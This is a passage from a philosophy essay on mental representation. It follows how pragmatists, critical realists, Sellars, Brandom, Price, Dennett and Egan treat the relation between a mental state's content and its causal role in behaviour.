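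But we can also spoil the resemblance by changing the world. Suppose the driver is following the map in thick fog, and workers have moved the junction since the map was printed. The driver turns the wheel after the same distance as before and ends up in a field. The resemblance affected whether the journey succeeded, but the marks on the paper were enough to explain the turn.

The same is true of brain states. The structure of Nora's state is intrinsic to her brain and can help to move her arm, but the match between that structure and her kitchen is a relation to something outside her. O'Brien acknowledges that every theory of mental representation has to appeal to relations of this kind. If someone secretly rearranged the kitchen, the match would be gone, but Nora would still begin the same reach. It is therefore not clear that the match explains how her state guides behaviour any better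 than a causal relation does.

Structural accounts still have the advantage of explaining why content and behaviour vary together without requiring a separate correlation between them. A vending machine responds to a coin's size and weight, which merely accompany its having come from a mint. A traveller reading a map responds to the distance between two dots, and that same distance represents how far apart the cities are. Changing the distance on the map changes both what the map represents and what the traveller does.

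The advantage is clearest for contents such as distance, direction and order. O'Brien leaves open whether his solution extends from thermostats to human thought, and the belief that there is water in the glass is a hard case. Nora and her duplicate on Twin Earth have states with the same structure, which mirror the layouts of their respective kitchens equally well. This shared structure could help explain why they both reach to the left, but it cannot determine that Nora's belief is about water and her duplicate's is about XYZ.

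## Ideas as events and as meanings in pragmatism and critical realism

The British philosopher F. H. Bradley complained in *The Principles of Logic* (1883) that philosophers often treated ideas as mental events when they should have discussed what the ideas mean. He distinguished three sides of an idea. When Nora thinks of water, the idea's *existence* as a psychic fact is the event in her mind at that time. The idea also has a particular character. She may picture a blue jug with a chipped handle. Bradley calls this character the idea's *content*, though the word now usually refers to what an idea represents. The idea's *meaning* is the part of that character she uses to stand for water, ignoring the jug and the chip.

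Nora's image soon fades, but her brother can mean the same thing with a different image. Bradley's meanings therefore play much the same role as Frege's senses. For Bradley, to judge is to refer such a meaning to a reality beyond the act of judging. Separating the meaning from the mental event explains how two people can share a meaning, but not how that meaning comes to apply to anything.

### Moore's charge against given ideas

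The American pragmatist A. W. Moore argues in *Existence, Meaning, and Reality in Locke's Essay and In Present Epistemology* (1903) that this cannot be explained if ideas are simply *given*, or found ready-made by the mind. Pragmatists held that we should understand thought through its part in action. Moore's main example is John Locke, who defined knowledge as perceiving whether our ideas agree or disagree. On that definition, we can be certain that gold is malleable if our idea of gold includes malleability. But we can be equally certain that all centaurs are animals, and Locke himself asked what use such truths are.

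Locke therefore added that ideas must agree with real things. Moore replies with a dilemma. If an idea comes already connected to the thing, error is impossible. If it comes without that connection, we cannot check whether they agree.

Moore thinks Bradley has the same problem. Bradley describes error as a collision between an idea and reality, which we notice through "disorder, confusion, and pain". But he also holds that reality is complete and unchanging. Moore asks how an idea that merely copies such a reality could collide with it, or cause anyone pain. In practice, Bradley judges ideas by what happens when people act on them, but his general theory doesn't explain why this would show whether an idea copies reality.

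This is a good objection to treating ideas as pictures that nobody uses, but it is less effective against the view that representations both copy and guide. A driver who relies on an inaccurate map may end up in the wrong place, although the road has not moved. Moore considers the reply that we move even if reality does not, and asks how an idea of something motionless could influence our movements. The map example suggests an answer, since the driver uses the distances on the map to decide when to turn.

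Moore's own account starts from habit. Someone used to cleaning gold in liquids coordinates eye and hand without thinking. One day they put the gold in aqua regia, a mixture of acids that dissolves it. The hand closes on nothing, and the habit breaks down. Moore identifies existence with the broken habit and meaning with the work of rebuilding it. To conclude that gold dissolves in aqua regia is to establish a new habit of handling gold, and the conclusion is true if it restores the coordination of eye and hand. *Experience and Objective Idealism*, an essay by Moore's teacher John Dewey, similarly describes a concept as a practical activity that someone now carries out consciously instead of blindly.

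Moore's account avoids the dilemma because an idea begins as a response to something that has already gone wrong. But restoring a habit seems too easy a test of truth. Suppose the person concludes that a thief keeps taking gold from that jar, and never uses the jar again. They handle gold successfully from then on, but there was no thief. Moore could reply that the mistake will eventually cause trouble, since he regards error as unfinished work. But it might not, and the belief would still be false.

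### A smell and a rose

In *The Experimental Theory of Knowledge* (1906), Dewey gives a more careful account of how an event comes to have meaning. He imagines a smell that leads someone to a rose, then gradually complicates the case.

1. The person smells something, moves, and ends up picking and enjoying a rose. An observer could see that the smell led to the rose. But the person has no memory or anticipation that connects the smell, the movement and the enjoyment, so the smell is only an event.
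2. The enjoyment now includes a sense that the smell led to it. Looking back, the person can say that the smell meant the rose, but it did not mean this to them at the time. Dewey calls the smell "cognitive" in this case.
3. The smell occurs again. This time the person expects a rose, and the expectation sets off a search for one. The smell now means the rose while it is happening, and Dewey calls it "cognitional".
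4. The search either leads to a rose or ends in disappointment.

Many of Dewey's contemporaries would have objected to the first stage, because they thought that having a smell in consciousness was already a way of knowing it. Dewey replies that being a smell is different from being known as a smell. He returned to the point in *Essays in Experimental Logic* (1916), arguing that most people usually encounter things as something to seek, avoid, enjoy or use. Philosophers overlook this because they spend so much time on cases where someone is trying to know something.

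The third stage bears on the puzzle of how someone can think of what is not there. The rose is out of sight and may not exist, yet the person is somehow already concerned with it. Dewey says that the rose is present *as absent*, in a different way from the smell, and that this is no more contradictory than seeing something as fifty rods away. This is a fair description of expecting something, but it doesn't explain what makes it an expectation of a rose and not a violet, because Dewey's essay defines knowledge as an experience in which one element "means or intends" another. That definition relies on the notion of meaning to specify when an event has meaning for someone.

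Dewey writes that when the search fails, the smell meant a rose and yet did not mean a rose. He is using "mean" in two senses. The person took the smell as a sign of a rose, but this smell was not a sign of one. Dretske later drew a similar distinction between what a state represents and what it indicates. In both accounts, a state can misrepresent because it can have the function of pointing to something even on an occasion when that thing is absent. Dretske's learner acquires a representation through past success, whereas Dewey's person must also expect the result.

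Dewey adds that whatever makes the smell misleading must make some detectable difference to the smell itself. Otherwise, he argues, we could never use it to correct our mistakes, and being right would be a matter of luck. This seems too strong. A perfumer might copy the scent of a rose so exactly that nobody could smell the difference. Someone who followed the scent to a bottle would still be mistaken, and could learn to check for bottles. Dewey falls back on the claim that the smell will at least seem less certain after the disappointment. That is probably true, but this change comes after the mistake, so it cannot be what made the expectation mistaken.

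### One experience in two series

If the smell can be a mere event at one time and mean a rose at another, it need not be made of special mental material. Dewey says that calling a smell "mental" means only that it now has an intellectual function, and he credits William James with the idea that this function is an added relation.

James had made a bolder proposal in 1904, that the world consists of "pure experience", which is neither mental nor physical in itself. The same piece of it can count as a thought or as a thing, depending on the series it belongs to, just as the point where two lines cross is on both lines. For example, the room in which someone sits reading belongs to the history of a house, along with its carpenters and previous owners. It also belongs to the reader's history, between their earlier and later thoughts. As part of the house, the room would take an earthquake or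 a gang of men to destroy, but as part of the reader's experience it ends when they close their eyes.

This is an attractive explanation of how a mental event could reach something outside the mind. When all goes well, the reader's experience of the room is the room itself, taken in another series, so it does not have to reach the room. The explanation works less well when Nora believes that a glass of gin contains water. No water belongs to the history of that glass, so the water she believes in cannot be a point at which the two series cross.

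James handled thoughts of absent things differently. He imagined sitting at home and thinking of Memorial Hall, a building at Harvard ten minutes' walk away. His image of it may be dim or inaccurate, but it is still a thought of that building because he could walk there, recognise the hall, and find that what he had in mind continued into what he now saw. On this view, a thought is about the thing it would lead to. Nora's belief would lead her to the glass, where she would taste gin and be disappointed.

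Charles Morris, an American philosopher later known for his work on signs, develops this side of pragmatism in *Six Theories of Mind* (1932). He compares being mental to being a paperweight or playing Hamlet. A stone can be a paperweight today and just a stone tomorrow without any change in what it is made of. Likewise, for Morris, an event is mental when it functions as a symbol. Dewey accepted Morris's account of his views.

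The paperweight example helps explain how one thing can be both an event and a bearer of meaning, since no one is puzzled that a stone can also be a paperweight. It is less helpful for explaining whether events have their effects *because* of what they mean. The stone keeps the papers in place because it is heavy, not because it is a paperweight. Similarly, the smell might start the search because of its effect on the nervous system, and we might then describe this as its meaning a rose.

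Dewey can reply that at the first stage, the person would walk in the same direction whatever the smell had led to before, whereas at the third, the result of the search changes how the smell affects them. If they find a bottle where they expected a rose, they will be more cautious next time. So an event that means something to someone has different effects, over time, from one that does not. However, a physiologist could presumably explain the change by what the nervous system retains from earlier searches. As with Dretske's structuring causes, it is not clear whether the meaning adds to these causes or summarizes them.

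### The critical realists

Other American philosophers thought the pragmatists had made the connection between idea and thing too close. In 1920 seven of them, including Roy Wood Sellars, George Santayana, Durant Drake, Charles A. Strong and Arthur Lovejoy, published *Essays in Critical Realism*. They were *realists* because they held that physical things exist whether or not anyone knows them, and *critical* because they denied that these things are part of anyone's experience. They thought we could not explain error otherwise. If Nora's experience contained the very glass she was looking at, it would be hard to see how she could be mistaken about it.

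Sellars, father of the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, distinguishes the knower, the idea through which they know, and the physical thing they know. When Nora looks at the glass, only her idea of it is in her. She knows the glass through that idea and cannot set the idea aside to compare the two. According to Morris, Sellars holds that she learns only the order or structure of the physical world. That leaves Sellars open to Newman's objection that we learn very little from a claim about structure unless we can say which relations we mean.

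Santayana and Drake say that what appears to Nora is an *essence*, a quality or pattern considered apart from whether anything has it. When she seems to see a red spot on a wall, the essence red appears to her whether or not the spot is there, and her perception is correct only if it is. This explains error simply, and it lets Nora and her brother share what they see, because one essence can appear to both. For Santayana, essences are eternal and have no effects. He says we take them to reveal a physical world out of "animal faith", an instinctive trust that we cannot prove to be justified.

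Morris finds it hard to understand how an organism could find its way around by means of essences that "somehow float in at the proper moment". A similar difficulty arises in explaining how people grasp Frege's thoughts. Husserl avoided that difficulty by saying that Nora's act is an *instance* of its content, as a slip of paper is an instance of red. Santayana cannot say this so easily, because he takes the essence to be what appears to Nora, and when she sees a red spot, her experience is not itself a red spot.

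Strong at first accepted essences but later replaced them with "phantasms", which are particular appearances that exist only while someone has them. He nevertheless thought that perception puts us directly in touch with things. To explain how, he imagines a child who has never been to the cinema watching a film while people behind the screen do exactly what it shows. If one of them stabs another and the child runs to tell the police, the child will be right. Strong claims that the child would also be seeing the real performance. But the child would have run to the police even if nobody had been behind the screen. Unless something connects the film with the people behind it, the child seems to be right only by luck, so resemblance alone is not enough for the child to see them.

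### Lovejoy on absent things

Lovejoy's case for a separate idea depends less on perception than on thoughts about things that are elsewhere or in the past. In 1922 he and Dewey argued in print about someone who sees smoke and thinks of a fire. Dewey held that the smoke is a sign of the fire, and that the smoke, the fire, and the relation between them are all non-mental. Lovejoy's reply, as Morris reports it, goes roughly as follows.

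1. The presence of smoke is not enough for someone to know about a fire that they cannot see. The fire must also figure in their present experience in some way.
2. The fire itself is absent.
3. So something else must be present in its place, a sort of "deputy-fire".
4. This deputy is what philosophers have traditionally called an idea, and it is mental.

The argument is even stronger for memory. If the fire went out yesterday and Nora remembers it today, her remembering happens when there is no fire. James's crossing lines cannot explain this case, because an event happening today cannot be the same event as yesterday's fire. Nora also cannot walk back to the fire, as James could walk to Memorial Hall.

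Morris replies that the deputy could be a state of the organism. Dewey himself describes images as qualities of partial bodily behaviour. Morris accepts the earlier steps of the argument, including that knowledge needs a vehicle. He denies only the last step, that the vehicle must be mental in some sense that excludes its being physical.

That disagreement depends largely on definitions. Lovejoy counts something as physical only if it exists when nobody perceives it, can in principle affect many observers, and obeys the laws of physics. He calls anything that fails this test mental. Morris objects that calling something mental then means only that it is not physical. The relation of being *between* two things may not obey any law of physics, but it would be strange to call it mental for that reason. This is a good objection, but it doesn't affect the useful part of Lovejoy's argument, which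 is that a thought about an absent fire is not the fire, whatever the thought is made of.

Morris is less convincing when he tries to show that the things we perceive can be part of our experience. Lovejoy points out that light from a star takes a long time to arrive, so someone may see a star that no longer exists. Morris answers that nobody can see such a star, because if anyone sees it, at least one component of it still exists, its appearance. This saves the theory by treating a star's appearance as part of the star, which is hard to accept when the rest of the star was destroyed centuries ago.

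### Existence and meaning in the double-aspect view

Strong, Drake and Sellars also held a *double-aspect* view, on which mental states are brain processes as they are from the inside. Someone examining Nora's brain sees cells and electrical activity, while Nora, who has those same states, feels a pain or sees a colour. If this is right, one state can both be mental and have physical effects, which seems to solve at least part of the dual-role problem.

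Morris makes two criticisms. The first concerns the word *datum*, which critical realists used for whatever appears directly to a person. Morris says they confuse "function and existence" by using the word both for something that exists, such as a patch of colour in someone's experience, and for what that thing means. In the case of the red spot on the white wall, Strong thought that the error was in perception itself, and that a red phantasm must therefore appear. Morris replies that the red may be an ordinary event in the perceiver, and that the error is in taking it to belong to the wall, which is a mistake about what the event means. Strong answered that a person who sees something white in a churchyard, and reacts to it as to a spirit, thereby *produces* a ghost. Morris asks whether anything happens beyond the person acting as if the white thing meant a ghost.

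Morris seems to be right that someone can be wrong about a churchyard without there being a special unreal object for them to be wrong about. But his criticism doesn't apply equally to all the critical realists. Strong distinguished the mental state *through* which something appears from what appears, so he did not confuse the event of perceiving with its object. Lovejoy rejected the double-aspect view, and his deputy-fire is meant to be an existing event that stands for something else. He could accept Morris's distinction between existence and meaning.

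Morris's second criticism is about the supposed inside of the brain. Nora notices pains and images, while a biologist notices cells. Morris argues that this shows only that each observes some features of a single organism and misses others, not that what Nora observes is the inner nature of what the biologist observes. This weakens the argument for the double-aspect view, though the view could still be true. Strong might reply that Morris has not explained why there is anything for Nora to feel. Morris admits that some nature is necessary for this, but denies that calling it "sentience" explains anything.

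Even if both criticisms fail, the double-aspect view does not by itself explain how a mental state has meaning. Its two aspects are how a state is physically and how it feels, and both belong to the state's existence, in Bradley's sense. Nora's thought of yesterday's fire could have an electrical pattern on the outside and a feeling on the inside without either making it a thought about a fire.

### Beliefs about the remote past

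The usual objection to pragmatism is that a belief about the past seems to be true or false regardless of its consequences. A person can test a belief about a rose by looking for it, but nobody can go back and count the fronds of a Jurassic fern. If the fern had an even number, anyone who believes so is right, even if the belief never helps or disappoints them.

Moore accepts the most surprising consequence of his view, that the past "is still in the making". His example is gold, which people once thought insoluble and now think soluble. But only their belief changed. Gold would have dissolved in aqua regia before anyone knew that it would. Moore seems to have confused the past with people's beliefs about it, which is similar to the confusion of existence and meaning that Morris found in the critical realists.

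Dewey's reply to Lovejoy was more careful. He distinguished the *subject-matter* of a judgment, which may be entirely in the past, from its *object*, which also includes the connections between the past event and the present or future. Suppose Nora wonders at work whether she locked her front door this morning. The locking, if it happened, is in the past, but she wants to know because of what it means for the house now, and she can find out by asking a neighbour to try the handle. Dewey thought that we generally make judgments about the past because of some present question, and test them by what we can still find, such as documents or fossils.

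This is a plausible account of how we inquire into the past, and it answers the complaint that pragmatists cannot make sense of history. But it doesn't show that the truth of the judgment depends on those later findings. If Nora forgot to lock the door and a burglar locked it on the way out, the neighbour will find it locked, and Nora's belief that she locked it will pass the test even though it is false.

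Dewey could say that further inquiry would expose the mistake, perhaps because the burglar left fingerprints. That answer works for the door but not for the fern, which may have left no trace. He might then deny that a guess about its fronds is a genuine judgment, since *The Experimental Theory of Knowledge* holds that truth and falsity arise only where someone is concerned with whether a meaning is reliable. But a palaeontologist could be seriously concerned about the fern and guess that it had an odd number of fronds. The guess would be wrong, although no later experience would ever reveal the error.

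## Meaning as a norm or an attribution

The palaeontologist's guess about the fern is wrong, even though the mistake will never harm anyone. This suggests that a state's causes and effects may not explain its content. Several philosophers attribute all the causing to the physical state and locate its meaning elsewhere, either in the rules that govern how people speak and think or in the descriptions people give of one another.

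Wilfrid Sellars developed the classic rule-based version of this view. In *Being and Being Known* (1960) he distinguishes *picturing* from *signifying*, which philosophers had conflated. Picturing is a matter-of-fact correspondence between a thinker's inner states and its surroundings. Signifying is what we attribute to a word or a thought when we say what it means.

### Sellars's robot

Sellars started from the medieval doctrine, held by followers of Thomas Aquinas, that a mind knows things by sharing their form. As Sachs (2018) explains in *In Defense of Picturing*, Sellars agreed that mind and world correspond in form but denied that this correspondence is meaning. He thought the Thomists assumed that the world comes already sorted into categories, which it stamps on the mind as a seal stamps wax. This assumption is one version of what he called the *myth of the given*.

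To show what the correspondence could be instead, Sellars describes a robot.

1. The robot sends out high-frequency radiation. The reflections vary with the layout of its surroundings and of its own body.
2. It wanders about, scanning as it goes, and records the results on a tape. Sellars calls these records "observations", in quotation marks.
3. It adds further entries to the tape by deduction from earlier ones and by generalising from past cases.
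4. Its makers have wired in certain "resolutions". The robot applies these to the circumstances it has recorded, and the result controls its movements.
5. It gradually copes better with its surroundings, and the tape comes to contain a more adequate and detailed picture of them.

If we described the robot in human terms, we would say that it knows more and more facts. But an engineer could explain everything it does by the patterns on the tape and the wiring that responds to them. Suppose the robot is in Nora's kitchen, and the tape has the glass ten centimetres closer than it is. The gripper will close on air, and the engineer can explain why without mentioning what the robot believes.

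Sellars says that the tape is a picture in a sense that the logic of relations can explain, so the relations among its entries match relations among things in the kitchen. Newman objected that such matches are easy to find. In *Science and Metaphysics* (1967) Sellars adds that the objects must cause the picture, which excludes accidental matches with other rooms or with the seasons. Picturing is therefore much like the structural representation that O'Brien and others defend. Unlike them, Sellars denies that it amounts to meaning.

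### Meaning as a role

According to Sellars, someone who says that the German word "Wasser" means water is telling English speakers that "Wasser" does the same job in German as "water" does in English. On this view, saying what a word means does not report a relation between the word and a thing. Gauker (2026) therefore describes Sellars as approaching meaning through translation, though Sellars might have rejected that description.

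For Sellars, rules define a word's job. Some govern what to say in response to what is in view, such as a glass of water. Others govern inference, for example from "this is water" to "this is a liquid". A third group connects words with action, so someone who says "I'll pick it up now" should then pick it up. He thinks thoughts have the same kind of job in a sort of inner language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars* credits him with the first explicit functionalist account of intentional states, which defines them by the roles they play.

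Sellars used the comparison with a chess piece. A bishop can be made of wood or ivory, and it is a bishop because of the rules for moving it. Similarly, Nora and her brother can share a belief even though different neurons are firing in each of them, because the two patterns of firing have the same role. Nora does not need to grasp a timeless object to have the belief.

If the role included only what goes on inside the thinker, Oscar1 and Oscar2 would mean the same by "water". Sellars's rules also cover responses to things in the environment, so on his account the two can mean different things. But Morgan and Piccinini complain that philosophers who extend roles into the world like this do little to explain the relation they rely on.

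The comparison with chess is less helpful for the causal question. A player moves the bishop diagonally because it is a bishop, but the player knows the rules, whereas nothing in Nora's head consults rules before moving her arm. Sellars answers that people who already speak train children until their responses conform to the rules. The rules therefore help explain how Nora's brain came to be organised as it is, much as past success does in Dretske's account. But when she reaches for the glass, her brain state acts through its physical properties, and she finds the glass because of what the state pictures. Sellars gives up the idea that what the state signifies also guides her hand.

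### Commitments and entitlements

The American philosopher Robert Brandom develops the idea of a role under rules and does without picturing. In *Making It Explicit* (1994) he explains content by what speakers hold one another to. Someone who makes a claim undertakes a *commitment*, and others may ask whether they are *entitled* to it. If Nora says that there is water in the glass:

- she is also committed to there being a liquid in the glass, even if this has not occurred to her;
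- she is normally entitled to conclude that it is safe to drink, though she might lose that entitlement if she learned where the water came from;
- she cannot be entitled to add that the glass is empty, because the two claims exclude each other.

The content of what she says is its place in this network. Someone could train a parrot to squawk "red" whenever it sees something red, and the parrot might be as reliable as any person. Brandom denies that the parrot would be saying that anything is red, because it does not treat its squawk as a reason for anything or as ruling out "green".

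Brandom argues that this does not make truth depend on what people agree to, because "the glass holds water" and "I am entitled to claim that the glass holds water" rule out different things. If the glass holds gin, the first is false, but the second may still be true, because Nora may have excellent evidence that it holds water. So the two claims have different contents, and speakers who follow the rules can already distinguish what is so from what anyone is entitled to say. The same distinction applies to the fern. His argument is a good answer to the suspicion that a social account of content makes all claims *about* society, and it makes room for objective content without a third realm.

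A commitment, though, is a status, like owing money. When Nora's brother writes a cheque for rent he owes, his acknowledgment of the debt causes him to write it, not the debt itself. Brandom likewise holds that acknowledging a commitment disposes people to act. But an acknowledgment is an event in a person and has a content, so we can ask whether it causes the action because of that content. Brandom has a detailed account of how different people can share a content, but he leaves this causal question largely unanswered.

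### Two concepts of representation

The philosopher Huw Price accepts both kinds of representation in Sellars's distinction and argues that they are different concepts. An *e-representation* is a state that varies with something in the environment, as a fuel gauge varies with the fuel. An *i-representation* has content because of its role in inference. Price thinks philosophers have wrongly assumed that whatever has content must also have the function of matching some part of the world.

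The claim that seven is a prime number has content in the inferential sense because it follows from some claims and rules out others. For it to have this content, no one's brain state has to vary with the number seven, which never varies. Price would say something similar about claims about what is possible or right. The inferential account therefore has an advantage over functional theories of content, which struggle with mathematics.

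Nora's belief about the water is harder to classify because it seems to be both kinds of representation. It varies with what is in the glass, and other people can hold her to its consequences. If these are separate matters, we need to explain why the state that responds to water also has the inferential role of "there is water". Price allows that some kinds of talk are more e-representational than others, but this describes the overlap without explaining it. Sachs complains that Price does not engage much with the sciences that could explain it. Presumably, part of the explanation is that children learn the word "water" from people who use it when water is present, so the explanation again involves the causal history that Dretske and Shea discuss.

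### Norms before thinkers

Accounts based on rules have difficulty explaining how anyone comes to follow the rules. Hutto and Satne, whose argument Sachs reports, present this as a dilemma about learning a first language. A child learning one must notice similarities and differences in the sounds people make and in what they do, which seems to require some ability to classify things. If only people who have mastered a language can classify things, the child would have to know a language before learning one. The first speakers would have had the same problem, without any teachers.

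Hutto and Satne suggest that children start with a more primitive directedness, "Ur-intentionality", which lets them respond to things selectively without representing them as being any particular way. Sachs appeals to picturing instead. An infant's brain could map its social surroundings, much as the robot maps a kitchen, and the infant could use the map to learn to speak. Though limited, this is a good reply because the robot shows how a system might respond very flexibly without following any social rules.

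If the infant's map can be wrong, it has a condition under which it is correct, and so it has content in at least a basic sense before the child has learned any rules. Sachs accepts that the accuracy of such maps may be best understood in semantic terms, and he distinguishes this semantics from that of conversation. That seems reasonable, but the dual-role problem then arises again for the maps. If the map cannot be wrong, the problem does not arise, but then it is hard to see how the infant could misunderstand its surroundings and learn to do better.

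Ruth Millikan, who studied with Sellars, locates meaning in the map itself. She argues that evolution supplies natural norms and that intentionality consists in what Sellars called picturing. She also thinks that a simple animal's representations both describe and direct. A frog's visual state, for example, would both represent the prey and trigger the strike, whereas Sellars's robot keeps its records separate from its resolutions. Rules may still explain what language adds, such as the ability to state a theorem or take responsibility for a claim. They less plausibly explain content in general, since rats and infants seem to get things wrong without having rules to follow.

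### The intentional stance

Unlike Sellars, who relies on rules, Daniel Dennett relies on prediction. He illustrates his view with a chess computer. Someone taking the *physical stance* could in principle predict its next move from the voltages in its circuits. Someone who knew the program could take the *design stance* and predict that the machine will do what its programmers designed it to do. But most opponents take the *intentional stance*. They treat the machine as if it knew the position and wanted to win, and expect it to make the best move available.

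For Dennett, a system has beliefs if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably and in enough detail, and there is no further fact about whether it *really* has them. In Morgan and Piccinini's example, we could explain a mosquito's bite by a desire to annoy us, but it is more charitable to suppose that it is looking for food. Two interpretations may be equally charitable and predict equally well, and Dennett holds that nothing inside the creature then determines which is right.

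Morgan and Piccinini note that many people take Dennett's view to imply that beliefs are a convenient fiction, a description he resisted. He imagined Martians who could predict everything people do from physics, without thinking of anyone as having beliefs. Watching a stockbroker order shares, they could predict every movement of the broker's fingers, but they would miss the fact that countless other movements, or words spoken into a telephone, would have placed the same order. The pattern that these different ways of ordering share exists whether or not anyone notices it.

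Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity. We can explain why a glass tips over by saying that its centre of gravity is no longer above its base, even though the centre of gravity of an empty glass is a point in the air inside it and does not push the glass. Similarly, Dennett holds that Nora's brain moves her arm, while her belief about the water belongs to the pattern in what she does and would do. He denies that there has to be one state in her head that is this belief and that moves her arm because it is about water, so he gives up the assumption that a single state both causes behaviour and bears content.

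One worry is that only something with a mind can adopt a stance. If Nora had beliefs only because an observer interpreted her, the observer would need a further observer, and so on. Dennett can avoid this regress by pointing out that the pattern is there without an observer, but we can then ask why it is there. Morgan and Piccinini object that interpretations of this kind do little to explain how brain mechanisms produce behaviour that we can describe so well in terms of beliefs.

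We know how the distribution of the glass's mass fixes its centre of gravity, and no part of the glass has to represent that point. Dennett can say that neuroscience will explain the pattern in Nora's behaviour in a similar way, without finding a separate state for each belief. This is possible, but it is a promise of an explanation, and we can't assess it without some idea of what the explanation would look like.

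### Egan on reaching for a glass

Frances Egan supplies one in *How to think about mental content* (2013), using a theory of reaching from the neuroscientists Shadmehr and Wise. Suppose Nora is sitting at the table and looking straight ahead. Her hand could take infinitely many paths to the glass, but it will usually move smoothly along a straight one. According to the theory, her brain performs three computations.

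1. It uses signals from her muscles and joints to compute where her hand is in relation to where she is looking. If θ stands for the joint angles, then f(θ) = x_hand.
2. It works out the position of the glass from her retinas and the direction of her eyes and head, and subtracts one position from the other: x_glass − x_hand = x_difference.
3. It converts the result into the changes in joint angle that will move the hand that far: g(x_difference) = Δθ.

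Suppose her hand is 10 centimetres to the right of the point she is looking at and 30 below it, and the glass is 15 to the left and 5 below. Ignoring depth, the positions are (10, −30) and (−15, −5). Subtracting the hand's position from the glass's gives (−25, 25), so her hand needs to move 25 centimetres left and 25 up. Her brain repeats the calculation as the hand moves, until the difference is zero.

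The second step is vector subtraction. Egan points out that a sailor could perform the same subtraction to find buried treasure, given the distance and bearing of the ship and the treasure from the home port. So "subtracts vectors" describes the mechanism without mentioning hands or glasses, and would be true of it in any surroundings.

On Egan's account, a device computes a mathematical function if the causal relations among its physical states match that function. In her simplest example, a device adds if we can pair its physical states with numbers so that the states paired with *n* and *m* cause it to go into the state paired with *n* + *m*. We can then say that its states represent those numbers. Egan calls this *mathematical content*, and thinks it is essential to a state when we describe that state as part of a computation.

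The vectors stand for the positions of a hand and a glass. This is their *cognitive content*, which is closer to what people ordinarily mean by "content". Egan regards it as a *gloss*, an informal description that helps scientists see how the computation explains what they set out to explain, in this case how people pick things up. A theory that mentioned only vectors would not obviously be about that. The linguist Noam Chomsky thinks that talk of what internal states represent has no place in the theory. Egan agrees that the gloss lies outside the theory proper, but argues that without it we could not see that the theory accounts for a capacity such as grasping or seeing.

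### Edges, shadows and edgedows

Egan uses another thought experiment to show how a scientist's purposes affect the gloss. Visua is a visual mechanism on Earth that computes depth from differences between the two retinal images. Its states vary with the edges of objects, so textbooks describe it as representing edges. Twin Visua is a physical duplicate on another planet, where light behaves differently. Its states vary with shadows, and tracking shadows helps creatures there see what is around them.

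An editor wants to sell one textbook on both planets, so the author writes that the mechanism represents "edgedows", a category that includes edges and shadows. This is accurate, but readers on Earth dislike it because they want to know how they see edges and have to work that out from an appendix. Sales fall, and the editor goes back to a separate gloss for each planet.

For Egan, the three candidate contents are equally respectable scientifically. "Edgedow" is not narrow content, since on a third planet the same mechanism might respond to something else. An author chooses among the three according to what readers want explained. Egan makes a similar point about the frog in the comments on *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, her summary of her 2025 book. A scientist who studies the frog's place in its environment might describe its state as representing a fly. One who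 studies its survival might prefer food, and one who studies how it catches prey might prefer a small dark moving thing. Millikan and Neander were each looking for the one correct content, but on Egan's view there isn't one.

Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, explains that the book applies the same approach to ordinary beliefs. When we say that the water in Nora's glass is at 20°C, we use the number to pick out a physical property by its place on a scale. We don't mean that the water's relation to the number 20 has any effect. Similarly, when we say that Nora believes "that there is water in the glass", we use those words to pick out a set of causes inside her by their place in a scheme for predicting what people do.

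This explains how abstract contents could be useful in causal explanations without having effects. The liquid in a thermometer rises because of the temperature, not the number, and the thermometer does not have to grasp the number. On the causal question, Egan therefore holds that Nora's arm moves because of the causes we pick out by mentioning water, and that her state's being about water adds nothing to those causes. She also gives up the idea that a special relation connects the state to the water.

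But beliefs, unlike temperatures, can be mistaken. Egan replies that we can call a state mistaken relative to a task. In poor light, Visua may respond to a shadow as it normally responds to an edge. It still computes the same function, but here the computation does not help the creature see what is there, so we say that Visua has misrepresented the shadow as an edge.

### Whether a gloss can explain success

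Suppose Nora reaches for the glass and gets it. Realists say she succeeds because her brain represents the position of the glass correctly. If that is only a convenient description, her success seems unexplained. Orlandi asks why attributing a belief about rain picks out the causes of rain-related behaviour rather than those of uncontrollable laughter. A realist can answer that the believer really does represent the rain.

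Egan replies that the theory also includes what she calls an *ecological component*, which consists of facts about the creature's normal environment. Sharp changes in light at several scales tend to occur where objects have edges, and certain internal states regularly occur when edges are in view. Together with the computation, these facts explain why the creature sees successfully. In Nora's case, the state that we gloss as representing the glass varies reliably with the glass's position, which is why subtracting her hand's position from it brings her hand to the glass.

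This answer removes much of the objection's force. It also brings Egan closer to Shea, who would say that the same correlation, used in the same way, gives the state its content. They still disagree, mostly about whether such facts select one content. Egan thinks they leave several candidates, and that we can choose among them only by appeal to our interests. Orlandi objects that even if we cannot specify exactly what a toad's neurons represent, they may still represent something, and some attributions may be better than others. That is right, just as a hill can be real although nobody can say exactly where it begins. Egan can accept the point about attributions, since she agrees that the way a system uses a state limits what we can sensibly take it to represent. But the hill example suggests that indeterminacy alone does not show that content is only a gloss.

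Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, question whether Egan can separate the mechanism from the gloss. To find a vehicle in the brain, researchers look for signals that correlate with something in the experiment, such as the appearance of a cue, and provisionally take the signals to represent it. They then revise their ideas about what the vehicle is and what it represents together. They may decide that the timing of a cell's firing matters more than its rate, or that the vehicle is a whole population of cells. Mace and Roskies argue that if researchers need content to find the vehicles, content must be part of the theory.

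Replying to a similar criticism of her summary, Egan says that scientists can use content to describe what they want to explain without using it in the explanation. This seems correct about causes. An old map may help someone find a buried pipe, but the map plays no part in how the pipe carries water. The criticism is stronger if the brain contains many overlapping patterns and only an assignment of content makes one of them *the* vehicle. Egan would then have to treat vehicles as partly dependent on our interests too, which would make it less clear that vehicles are causes while content is only a description.

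A scientist who glosses Nora's state as representing a glass is also thinking about a glass, and wants to explain something. Egan holds that mental states have accuracy conditions only relative to a gloss, so the scientist's thought would need its own gloss, as would the thought of whoever supplied that gloss. Egan can reply that the causes and correlations in each of these people exist without any gloss and are enough for the scientist to do the work. But whether the scientist is *right* about Nora would still depend on a further gloss, and it is hard to see how the series could end in a thought that is simply true or false.

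## Representation as a process of anticipation

Egan and Dennett deny that a state inside Nora both bears content and has effects because of that content. Process philosophers think these two roles seem to exclude each other only because we picture a representation as a thing with a meaning attached, which lets us ask how the meaning got there and whether it contributes to the thing's effects. By contrast, a tennis player's arm movement is a backswing only because it is a phase of a stroke, so nothing has to be added to direct it at the stroke to come. If Nora's belief about the water is likewise a phase of her dealings with the glass, there may be no separate meaning to connect with it.

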